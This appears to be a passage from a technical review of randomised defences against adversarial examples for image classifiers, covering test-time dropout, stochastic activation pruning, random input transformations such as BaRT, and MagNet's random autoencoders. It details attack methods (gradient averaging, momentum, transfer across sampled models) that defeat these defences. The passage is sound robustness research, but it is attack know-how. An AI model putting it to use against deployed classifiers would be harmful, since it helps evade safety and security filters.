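
A detector can run the classifier 30 or 50 times before it decides, but the classifier in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) runs once per picture. It draws one dropout mask and returns the thinned network's output. Dropout applies to a single layer near the end of a small network, and that layer has 200 units for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10.

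Wang and colleagues described the contest as a game in which the attacker and the defender know each other's strategies. The defender first tries training dropout rates between 0.3 and 0.7 and keeps the network with the best clean accuracy. With the weights fixed, the defender then raises the test dropout rate step by step until clean accuracy has fallen as far as the defender will accept. The procedure also generates adversarial examples at each step and records how many succeed, but this number does not affect when it stops. In practice, the defender picks the highest test dropout rate that keeps the classifier accurate enough, whatever the attacker does.

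The attacker receives the whole network and knows which layer uses dropout and at what rates. To compute a gradient, the attacker samples a thinned network, as in training. Wang and colleagues regarded this as the strongest kind of white-box attack. They did not describe averaging the gradient over several draws before each step.

Dropout at test time appeared to work well against Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack. On MNIST, a dropout rate of 0.5 reduced the attack's success from 100% to 13.89% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.7 reduced the attack's success to 43.33% and lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 77%.

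Other results are less encouraging. On CIFAR-10, using dropout only in training cut the success rate of a single-step attack from 32.48% to 15.87%, and using it at test time as well brought the rate down to 13.89%. On MNIST, the weaker attacks did better than the stronger one. With a dropout rate of 0.5 at test time, a single-step attack succeeded 19.56% of the time, and an older method that alters a few influential pixels succeeded 35.67% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the networks were trained with different dropout rates and the attacks could make different kinds of change. Still, when a single-step attack beats one with many steps, it is a standard sign of masked gradients.

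Wang and colleagues' explanation for their success also suggests masking. They sampled gradients for one picture 50 times and found that the values spread out as the test dropout rate rose. They considered this spread the key to the defence because it hinders an attacker who follows the gradients. But an attacker can average out this kind of spread by sampling the gradients repeatedly.

### How much noise the attacker has to remove

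The cost of averaging is easy to work out for a linear layer. Suppose units with outputs $h_1, \dots, h_n$ feed a score $s$ through weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. With dropout,

$$s = \sum_{j} w_j \frac{m_j}{q} h_j$$

where $m_j$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the score with respect to $h_j$ is $g_j = w_j m_j / q$. Its average and its relative noise (the standard deviation divided by the size of the average) are

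$$\mathbb{E}[g_j] = w_j, \qquad \frac{\operatorname{sd}(g_j)}{|w_j|} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The average gradient over random dropout masks is exactly the gradient of the full network without dropout. An attacker who averages over $N$ draws of the mask reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$.

| Probability that a unit stays on | Noise with 1 draw | With 10 draws | With 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
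| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.53 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

The last row is for a dropout rate of 0.7, which Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The formula does not include the number of units, which determines the number of possible masks.

PGD needs only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, and that sign can be wrong if the pixel affects several units. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss by 5 through one unit and lowers it by 2 through another, and each unit stays on with probability 0.7. The gradient of the full network is +3.

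| Units that stay on | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.49 | +4.29 |
| Only the first | 0.21 | +7.14 |
| Only the second | 0.21 | −2.86 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0 |

The average is again +3. An attacker who samples one mask moves the pixel the wrong way about one time in five, which falls to about one time in 200 with ten masks. An attacker who switches dropout off moves it the right way every time, using a single gradient.

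In a deep network the equality is only approximate. Most units output zero when their total input is negative, so dropping one unit can switch others on or off in later layers. If a unit receives +1 from one source and −1.2 from another, it is off in the full network and its gradient is zero. Under masks that drop only the second source, it is on and has a gradient, so the average over masks is not zero. The loss function adds further nonlinearity. The noise can also build up when several layers use dropout. Along one chain of connections through $L$ linear layers, the relative noise is $\sqrt{q^{-L}-1}$, which for six layers and $q = 0.7$ is 2.7 with one draw and 0.87 with ten. A pixel affects the answer through many such chains, and some of the noise cancels between them, but an attacker may still need many more than ten draws.

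### A re-test with averaged gradients

Defensive dropout has only one random layer, close to the output, so the linear calculation should describe it fairly well. The defence's two lead researchers later tested it with EOT in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019), which proposed a different randomised defence and used dropout as a baseline. They put dropout in the same place in a similar network and tried rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

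The attacker averaged over ten draws of the dropout mask at each step, and using more than ten brought no significant gain. PGD with one draw per step did almost as well. So did an attack that prepared the picture on the full network, with the dropout layer removed, and then submitted it to the classifier with dropout on. This attack needed a tenth of the computation that averaging did. It differs from a fixed-draw test because the defender still drew a new mask for every picture.

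If one draw per step is enough, the lack of averaging cannot be the main reason the 2018 attack succeeded only 43.33% of the time. The choice of attack probably mattered more. The 2018 attack stopped at the smallest change that worked, which a new mask can easily undo, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss. PGD could also make larger changes. The successful changes in 2018 had an average distance of about 1.1, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.7.

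Nobody independent of the inventors appears to have repeated the re-test. This is less worrying than it would be for a favourable result, because the inventors had no obvious reason to make their own earlier defence look weak.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Ordinary dropout harms the accuracy of a network that has not been trained with it. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, designed a version for networks that are already trained. It drops weakly active units more often than strongly active ones. The defence makes $r$ random draws from the units in a layer, choosing unit $j$ each time with probability

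$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

and keeps every unit that comes up at least once. The chance of survival is therefore $1-(1-p_j)^r$, and the defence divides the unit's output by this number to keep its expected value the same. In a layer of 100 units with 100 draws, a unit of average activity survives 63% of the time. One with ten times the average activity nearly always survives, and one with a tenth of it survives 10% of the time.

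Dhillon and colleagues started from game theory. In many games, such as rock, paper, scissors, a player whose strategy is known to the opponent does best to choose moves at random. Randomising helps in that game because no single reply beats all three moves. It would help a classifier in the same way if each change to a picture fooled only some of the thinned networks. If one change fools nearly all of them, the attacker does not need to guess which one will be used.

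One test of the defence on CIFAR-10 used an iterative attack that averaged each gradient over ten random draws. Another test applied adversarial examples made on the full network to the pruned one.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Full network | Pruned network, averaged attack | Pruned network, attack made on the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
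| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The averaged attack took the pruning into account but did much less damage than the attack that ignored it. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to the noise and computation involved in attacking a random network. A defence should be judged by the most successful attack against it, so this one's accuracy at 4/255 was at most 50.8%. The averaged attack also ran for only four steps at 4/255, because it changed each pixel value by 1 at every step and stopped when it could have used up the budget.

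Athalye and colleagues also used ten draws per step in their review, where their attack reduced this defence's accuracy to 0% at about 8/255 and 9% at roughly 4/255. They had trained a different network, so the 76.7% and 9% figures are not directly comparable, but the number of draws cannot explain the gap. Their attack took at least 100 steps. They also fixed a fault that made the gradients extremely large, which occurred because the defence sometimes divides by numbers close to zero. For example, if a unit has a 1% chance of survival, the defence multiplies its output by 100 whenever it survives.

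Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten, so that the attacker would not benefit from a random classifier's chance errors. Accuracy was still below 10% with perturbations of about 8/255.

### Noise in training and repeated votes

Later researchers kept the idea of dropout but changed when they applied the randomness or how the classifier used it. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2018) replaced the outputs of randomly chosen units with random noise during training, instead of setting them to zero as dropout does. This kind of randomness also makes separately trained networks less alike, which helps against an attacker who has to work on a copy of the network.

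Ge and colleagues invoked Kerckhoffs's principle and rejected tests in which the attacker does not know about the defence. They ran white-box attacks and what they called translucent-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the defence, the training procedure and the kind of training data, but not the trained weights. Earlier tests of this kind had usually prepared each picture against one substitute network. Ge and colleagues let the attacker train many substitutes, prepare pictures that fooled several at once, and discard any that failed to fool a separate set of networks. The resulting adversarial examples transferred significantly more often. Ge and colleagues reported that random spiking resisted both kinds of attack better than many earlier defences, especially when combined with adversarial training.

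A translucent-box attack is a reasonable test of how well a defence works while its weights are secret, but weights make a poor secret key. Ge and colleagues called success against white-box attacks the ultimate objective, and treated the translucent-box test as useful until someone achieves that objective.

*DDDM* (Chen, Li et al., 2022) combines test-time dropout with a model of how people and animals make decisions, in which the brain gathers noisy evidence until it is sure enough. The classifier runs one thinned network after another and records the top three classes from each, in order. It compares these rankings with those that ordinary training pictures of each class tend to produce, and updates the probability of every class by Bayes's rule. It returns the most probable class once that class reaches 99%, or after 25 runs if none does, so difficult pictures take longer.

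They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, using a network with dropout in six of its layers. Under attack, the undefended network kept 5.24% accuracy, and the defended one kept 68.46% with dropout rates of 0.8 in training and at test time. But those rates were the best of 25 combinations for that attack, and a defender doesn't know the attack in advance. With one pair of rates chosen to suit all the attacks in the study, robust accuracy was 36.76%. A single thinned network with the same rates had 35.87%, so accumulating evidence added less than one percentage point.

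Chen and colleagues' detailed list of attack settings does not include averaging over draws. With dropout in six layers at a rate as high as 0.8, the gradient from a single draw is extremely noisy, much more so than for defensive dropout. The figure of 36.76% could therefore reflect real robustness or only that noise, and distinguishing the two would require a test with many draws per step. Combining more answers may also reduce the protection randomness gives, because the classifier's final decision then depends less on which masks it drew and more on its average behaviour, which EOT lets an attacker predict.

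### What dropout adds by itself

Dhillon and colleagues compared their pruning method with dropout, using networks trained with and without dropout. The attacker averaged the gradient over draws. Networks trained with dropout were no more robust than the ordinary network, whether dropout was on or off at test time. In networks trained without dropout, applying it at a low rate at test time made little difference under small perturbations, but accuracy fell very quickly under larger ones.

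In their 2019 study, Wang and colleagues divided the increase in failed attacks by the loss of clean accuracy, both in percentage points. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, this ratio was about 0.8 for dropout and about 7.4 for adversarial training. Dropout did better on MNIST, with a ratio of 17.9, partly because a moderate dropout rate reduces accuracy so little there. But digits are much easier to classify than photographs, and Carlini and Wagner had already warned against judging a defence on MNIST alone.

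There appear to be no tests from 2025 or 2026 of test-time dropout as a defence for image classifiers. The nearest recent evidence comes from networks that detect malicious internet traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, May 2026) compared about 2,200 configurations of such networks under three gradient attacks. Training with a dropout rate of 0.5 did not clearly change how often the attacks succeeded, but the number of layers, the number of input features and the type of unit did. The networks used dropout only in training, and traffic data differ considerably from images, so the result is weak evidence about secret masks.

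For image classifiers, the evidence against relying on dropout alone is fairly strong. A secret mask can force an attacker to make larger changes than would otherwise be needed, but on CIFAR-10 those changes still fit within the usual limit on their size. Dhillon and colleagues suspected that dropout offers little protection because training encourages the thinned networks to behave alike. These networks also share weights, so they mostly make the same mistakes on adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner thought a randomised defence might still work if someone found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring between its random versions, but dropout does not prevent this transfer.

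## Random transformations of the input image

Some defences randomly resize, blur, rotate or recolour each picture before an ordinary network classifies it, rather than changing the network as dropout does. The transformation may destroy the precise pattern of pixel values that an adversarial example depends on, while leaving the object in the picture recognisable. Early tests suggested that adversarial examples often failed to transfer between differently transformed copies of the same picture, a property that dropout lacked.

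### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an existing network that normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. The defence resizes each image to a random width and height of 299 to 330 pixels, keeping it square, and then places it at a random position on a blank square of 331 by 331 pixels. A 330-pixel image fits in 4 positions and a 299-pixel image in 1,089. Across all sizes, there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

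The defence needs no retraining and very little computation. Xie and colleagues tested it on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, choosing only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. With the defence on, the networks still classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of them correctly.

Xie and colleagues also considered attackers who knew about the defence. The strongest attacker would look for one change that fools the classifier under all 12,528 patterns, but they thought this "computationally impossible". Instead, they let the attacker prepare pictures against a small number of fixed patterns. The table shows the classifier's remaining accuracy after Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack.

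| Patterns the attacker prepared for | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None (attacker unaware of the defence) | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| 21 | 62.9% | 86.1% |

Xie and colleagues took the last row as evidence that the defence withstood even a very strong attack. But going from 1 pattern to 21 had reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by about a third, and nothing suggested that the decline would stop there. A single step along the gradient, changing each pixel value by 10, lowered accuracy even more, to 32.8%. The smallest-change attack was a poor test, as it was with dropout, because a new random draw easily undoes its changes. In one experiment the picture could sit in only four positions, one pixel apart. The attacker prepared for three of them, the defender used the fourth, and the ordinary network still got 70.2% of the pictures right.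 The failure of adversarial examples that break when moved by one pixel does not show that sturdier ones don't exist.

As with dropout masks, the number of possible patterns hardly matters to an attacker who averages over a sample of them. In their 2018 review, Athalye and colleagues sampled 30 random patterns at each step, averaged the gradients, and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

Before that review, Xie and colleagues had entered the defence in a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, combining it with an adversarially trained network and averaging the network's outputs over 30 patterns. It classified 92.4% of the adversarial examples correctly and came second among 107 defences. A network with the same kind of adversarial training but without the random steps scored 77.3% and came 56th.

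*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which the organisers ran every attack to produce altered pictures, then ran every defence on all of those pictures. The attacks came from independent teams with a strong incentive to win, which is an advantage over tests by a defence's inventors. But no attack could adapt to a particular defence. Kurakin and colleagues noted that defences which preprocess the picture had already failed against attackers who knew about them, though they could work well in practice against attackers who did not. The competition therefore measured how well a defence worked while its design was secret, and under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender should not rely on that secrecy.

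### A barrage of transformations

One response, described in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019), was to use far more randomness. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues combined 25 individually weak transformations, including blurring, added noise and compression, into a defence called BaRT, which applies a random selection of them in random order, each with random settings. They reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work. According to NVIDIA, whose hardware they used, the correct class was among the classifier's five best guesses for 57.1% of attacked pictures. Raff and colleagues tested attacks that averaged over as many as 40 draws and considered the computation required of an attacker prohibitive.

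BaRT went unbroken for three years. Several of its transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used these networks on the backward pass of their attack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) examined how well the imitations worked. Raff and colleagues could not release their code or weights but helped with the details, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All of Sitawarin and colleagues' attacks took 40 steps, averaged over random draws, and used a perturbation budget of 16/255.

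| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Trained imitations, as in the original test | 52.3% |
| Pretend that the transformations change nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

The small networks trained to imitate BaRT's transformations did worse than the crudest substitute available. Each of a network's output pixels could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, but cropping a 224-by-224 image can move its contents much further. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. BaRT applies several transformations in a row, so one bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain. Most of BaRT's transformations have exact gradients, and using them cut accuracy to less than half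 of what it was under the original style of attack.

### What made the stronger attack work

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They collected 33 transformations, replaced those without gradients with smooth alternatives, and used an automatic search to choose how often and how strongly to apply each one. The classifier averages its class probabilities over several transformed copies of the image. On Imagenette it kept 70.8% accuracy against the standard attack, PGD with EOT. A new attack with the same budget and knowledge of the defence reduced this to 6.3%. Neither attacker knew which transformations the defender would draw.

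Sitawarin and colleagues traced the difference to noise in the attacker's gradients. For a smooth, convex problem, the error left after $T$ steps is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient varies from one sample to the next. If there is no noise, four times as many steps reduce the error to a quarter, but the part that comes from noise only halves. Attacks on neural networks are not convex problems, but the measurements agreed with the formula in that attacks with less variable gradients did more damage. The new attack made three changes.

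The most technical one concerns the loss. Write $t_r(x)$ for the picture $x$ after the random transformation $r$. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses, while the new attack averages the classifier's scores first and computes one loss from the result:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(t_{r_i}(x)),y\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad L\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_{r_i}(x)),\,y\Big)$$

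It also replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. This gives every draw equal weight in the gradient. Under cross-entropy, a draw has little influence if the classifier is already sure of the right answer. If the classifier gives the correct class 99.9% under one draw and 50% under another, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is 500 times as large for the second draw. An average over ten draws may then depend on one or two of them and change greatly with the next ten.

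Another change came from research on transfer. As with dropout, the picture has to fool versions of the classifier that the attacker has not sampled. Sitawarin and colleagues tried four techniques that help adversarial examples transfer to unseen networks, and only one helped consistently. It gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through shortcuts, which are connections in many modern networks that carry information past a group of layers.

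The last change was to add momentum to the attack. Ordinary PGD uses only the latest gradient at each step, while an attack with momentum follows a running average of earlier ones, so random errors tend to cancel. The best length for this average varied between settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues combined six running averages of different lengths instead of choosing one.

| Attack on the tuned defence (Imagenette, 16/255) | Accuracy left |
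|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| New loss and shortcut weighting, no momentum | 51% |
| Combined momentum only | 23% |
| All three changes | 6.3% |

Momentum contributed most to the attack. It is a standard method for optimising with noisy gradients and is not specific to this defence. The number of steps also mattered, because the accuracy did not level off until the attack had taken more than a thousand.

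AutoAttack's randomised mode, which researchers still use for routine tests, reduced the same defence's accuracy only from 89.0% to 88.6%. The standard mode, with ten draws per gradient, reduced it to 85.5%. Sitawarin and colleagues say the attacks did so little partly because AutoAttack usually stops working on a picture once the classifier gets it wrong. A random classifier may make one mistake because of an unlucky draw, so the attacker does better to continue until the classifier gets the picture wrong on average.

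The outcome on CIFAR-10 was less dramatic. At 8/255, a version of the defence tuned for this dataset kept 33.8% accuracy against standard EOT and 29.9% against the new attack. The undefended network had no robustness, so random transformations seem to add some. But two adversarially trained networks without randomness kept 45.3% and 46.9%, with about the same clean accuracy. Combining random transformations with adversarial training gave 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and only 8.7% on Imagenette, where adversarial training alone gave 33% to 37%. Sitawarin and colleagues blamed the attack they used during training, which was limited to 50 steps and so produced weak examples.

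### Attacks that ignore the randomness

Breaking BaRT required a careful attack, but Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that randomness did not make most earlier defences much harder to attack. They took five defences that Athalye and colleagues or Tramèr and colleagues had broken by averaging gradients, and reran the published attack code with one sample per step.

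| Defence | Original attack (steps × samples per step) | Re-test (steps, one sample each) | Success of re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × up to 20,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise detector | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

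Every original attack had succeeded 100% of the time. Random cropping cuts 30 small patches from each picture and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions, but an attack that used one random patch per step did almost as well as one that used 30. Defeating random resizing took 200 gradients per picture instead of 30,000.

Gao and colleagues summarise the remedy as running PGD for longer with smaller steps, but the settings in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* vary. The attacks on the noise detector and on k-winners-take-all, which is not itself random, used more and smaller steps. The attack on random cropping used the same number of steps, each a hundredth of the original size. For activation pruning, only the number of draws changed. The attack on random resizing needed fewer steps, and their size stayed the same.

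A series of small steps already averages over draws, because the image hardly changes between steps and each gradient is a new sample at nearly the same point. Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the loss under 60% of the draws and lowers it under the other 40%. An attacker who uses one draw per step will brighten the pixel in about 60 of every 100 steps and darken it in the other 40, a net 20 steps in the right direction. If each step changes the value by 0.1/255, then 400 steps move it about 8/255, which is the usual budget, with a typical chance error of 2/255. With steps of 2/255, a single wrong step would undo a quarter of that distance, and the pixel value would keep moving back from the edge of the budget.

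EOT becomes useful when the random draws differ more. Gao and colleagues found no benefit from it against a defence that rotates each picture by up to 90 degrees in either direction, where 50 steps with one draw and 10 steps with five draws both succeeded every time. They then added very strong noise to the pictures, with a standard deviation of half the full range of pixel values, and required the attacker to produce a particular wrong class. With the same total number of gradients, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, and 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded 34.8% of the time. They still recommend EOT for a thorough test, but advise trying ordinary attacks first, because if testers try only EOT, its success gives the false impression that simpler attacks would have failed.

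### Why a usable classifier gives up the protection

A defender could respond by adding so much randomness that these attacks fail, but the network would then stop recognising ordinary pictures. Defenders usually solve this by training the network further on transformed pictures, until it gives the right label under almost every draw. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. They call a classifier $F$ invariant to a random transformation if

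$$F(t_r(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every draw } r \text{ and every picture } x$$

If the random transformation never changes how the network classifies an image, any image that fools the network without the transformation also fools it under every random draw. The attacker can therefore ignore the transformation and attack the network as if it were undefended.

A cipher that met the same condition would turn a message into the same cryptogram under every key, as in Shannon's degenerate system. Decrypting with a wrong key should yield nonsense, but the owner of a classifier needs it to give the same answer whichever transformation is drawn. The more consistently it does so, the more reliable the attacker's prediction becomes.

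Gao and colleagues tested this by running the same attack before and after the extra training. With up to six of BaRT's transformations on Imagenette, the training raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. They also added noise of varying strength to CIFAR-10 images and had the attacker aim for a specific wrong class with a budget of 8/255.

| Standard deviation of the noise (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Clean accuracy, before → after training | Attack success, before → after training |
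|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

Under strong noise, a classifier that was not trained on noise appears almost invulnerable, but it does little better than guessing among ten classes. Training on noise makes the classifier useful, but the attack then starts to work. It still fails more often than it succeeds at the higher noise levels, so some protection remains. However, an attacker who accepts any wrong answer would have an easier task, and some of the remaining protection may come from the way training on noise changes the network rather than from the secret random draw.

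### A model with one number

Gao and colleagues work through the argument in a model where each image is a single number $x$. The numbers in the two classes follow bell curves with variance 1, one centred on +1 and the other on −1. The undefended classifier assigns the class by the sign of $x$, and the attacker can move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$.

The classifier is right on $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$ of inputs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Under an attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$, an input stays correctly classified only if it lies more than 0.5 on the correct side of zero, which is true of $\Phi(0.5) = 69.1\%$ of inputs. Gao and colleagues measure robust accuracy only among inputs that were correctly classified before the attack, so by their measure the undefended classifier's robust accuracy is $69.1/84.1 = 82.2\%$.

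The defence adds a random number $r$ with mean 1 and variance 1. The mean represents the way in which real transformations make pictures look unlike the ones the network learned from. The classes are now centred on 2 and 0, with variance 2, while the classifier still uses zero as its border. With $\Phi'(z) = \Phi(z/\sqrt{2})$, its robust accuracy is

$$\frac{\Phi'(-\epsilon)+\Phi'(2-\epsilon)}{\Phi'(0)+\Phi'(2)} = 85.7\%$$

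Retraining moves the border to 1, halfway between the shifted classes, which gives $\Phi'(1-\epsilon)/\Phi'(1) = 83.9\%$. Finally, the defender classifies each input many times with new random draws and takes a majority vote. This cancels out the noise, so the classifier again classifies by the sign of $x$, as it did without the defence.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy among inputs correct before the attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
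|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Defence added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| After retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

We calculated the last column by multiplying the two before it; Gao and colleagues do not report it. By their measure, the defence at first makes the classifier more robust. But the share of all inputs that it classifies correctly under attack falls from 69.1% to 60.9% and never exceeds the undefended figure. The apparent gain arises because the defence pushes one class away from the border and the other onto it. Half of the second class is now misclassified even without an attack, so their measure excludes that half, and the remaining inputs come mostly from the class that is harder to attack.

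In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a shorter account of the work, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues similarly attribute the robustness of such defences to the errors that the randomness introduces. They contrast this with the robustness that adversarial training provides.

### How far the theorem reaches

Gao and colleagues also prove that, in this model, robust accuracy strictly falls as the classifier becomes more invariant, first by moving its decision boundary towards 1 and then by majority vote. The proof assumes that the defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 to the input, that the vote comes last and uses very many draws, and that the attack budget is 1.

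At that budget, exactly 50% of all inputs stay correct under attack, wherever the border lies and with or without the vote. Robust accuracy in the theorem is therefore 50% divided by clean accuracy, so it falls only because clean accuracy rises. This supports Gao and colleagues' view that the robustness came from errors. It also means we can learn little from the theorem about how randomness affects the attacker.

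The model does not capture the main benefit defenders hope to get from a secret draw. Its input is a single number, so the best attack is always to push that number towards the other class, whatever the value of $r$, and knowing the draw would not help the attacker. A real image has thousands of pixel values, so different draws could require different changes, and a change that works against one draw might fail against another. The theorem cannot rule this out. The evidence that it seldom happens comes from the experiments, which cover noise and a small part of BaRT, and from the attacks on individual defences.

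Invariance requires the draws to agree on every possible picture, but a usable classifier needs them to agree only on ordinary ones. The argument would not apply to a defence whose draws agreed on ordinary pictures and disagreed on altered ones, and Gao and colleagues name this as one goal for future work. The extra training did not produce such a defence in their experiments, because making the draws agree on ordinary pictures also made them agree on the attacker's.

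The argument assumes an attacker who knows which transformations the defender might use. Random transformations do help against an attacker who knows little and can submit only a few images, because they make it hard to tell whether a change has really worked. That attacker may still infer the transformations and average over them on another computer, unless the defender keeps changing the set. Gao and colleagues also make an exception for randomised smoothing, which adds noise and takes a majority vote to guarantee a decision.

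They do not claim that their findings apply to all defences that randomise something other than the image, although activation pruning failed the same re-test. They find it most promising to divide the task into independent parts, such as separate patches of an image, or networks between which adversarial examples do not transfer. Each part could then recognise ordinary images well, and an attacker who did not know which part the defender would randomly choose would have to defeat them all within a single perturbation budget.

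## Choosing a model at random

A defender can train several networks and choose one at random for each picture, instead of randomising a single network or its input. If no single change fooled more than one network, the attacker would have to guess which one the defender would choose. Meng and Chen (2017) built a defence called *MagNet* on this idea and compared its networks to the keys of a cipher. Other researchers broke it six months later without knowing the networks' weights or which one was chosen.

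### How MagNet works

MagNet leaves the classifier unchanged and puts autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input, in front of it. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoders on ordinary pictures only, and for CIFAR-10 they added a little noise to the input so that the autoencoders would learn to remove it. They expected an autoencoder to copy an ordinary picture almost exactly and to turn an adversarial example into something closer to an ordinary picture.

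The detector measures the copying error $\lVert x - AE(x) \rVert$, where $AE(x)$ is the autoencoder's copy of the picture $x$, and rejects the picture if the error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold so that a detector would wrongly reject at most 0.1% of ordinary MNIST digits, or 0.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. On CIFAR-10, two more detectors compare the classifier's probabilities for the picture with those for its copy. If no detector rejects the picture, the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, copies it and passes only the copy to the classifier.

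The detector works best on large changes, which leave a large copying error, and the reformer works best on small changes, which it tends to remove. Meng and Chen first tested MagNet on adversarial examples made against the undefended classifier, and counted rejecting an adversarial example as a correct decision. On MNIST, MagNet was correct on more than 99% of the examples from nine of the ten attacks and on 92% from the other. On CIFAR-10, it was correct on at least 76% of the examples from every attack, and on 93.7% from Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack, which reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. MagNet reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.6% to 86.8%.

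### Two secrets in one defence

Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet could withstand a white-box attack. An attacker who has an autoencoder's weights can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one larger network, and every adversarial example Meng and Chen made this way fooled the reformer. They proposed instead to defend against a "graybox" attacker, who knows everything about the classifier and the autoencoders' architecture, training data and training procedure, but not the autoencoders' weights. MagNet would pick an autoencoder at random from a collection for each session, set of pictures or single picture.

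This arrangement hides the autoencoders' weights and the choice of autoencoder. The weights stay the same for many pictures, so they serve as a secret key, though replacing them requires retraining. The choice is a random draw if MagNet makes it again for each picture.

To test the random choice, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders together on CIFAR-10 with a loss that rewards them for differing from one another:

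$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \text{MSE}\big(x, AE_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} \text{MSE}\Big(AE_i(x), \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} AE_j(x)\Big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two pictures. The first sum penalises poor copies, and the second, with $\alpha = 0.2$, rewards each autoencoder for departing from the average copy. The attacker then made adversarial examples against one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy was 0.0% or 0.1% when MagNet used the same autoencoder, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when it used another. Choosing at random among the eight gave about 81%, as expected if the attacker had a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly and the examples rarely worked against the other autoencoders.

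The attacker in this test had the weights of an actual autoencoder, which Meng and Chen's graybox attacker would not have. But the attack used them poorly. As in the early tests of dropout and random resizing, it searched only for the smallest change that worked, which a new random draw easily undoes. Meng and Chen also removed the detectors, because the attack could not handle several networks at once. They had argued that an attacker would need to fool every autoencoder in the collection, but they did not test an attack that tried to do this.

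### Thirty-two autoencoders against sixteen

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried such an attack. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own to stand in for the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for a change that would fool all 32. Their attack minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \sum_{j} \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d \sum_{j} \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\ 0\big)$$

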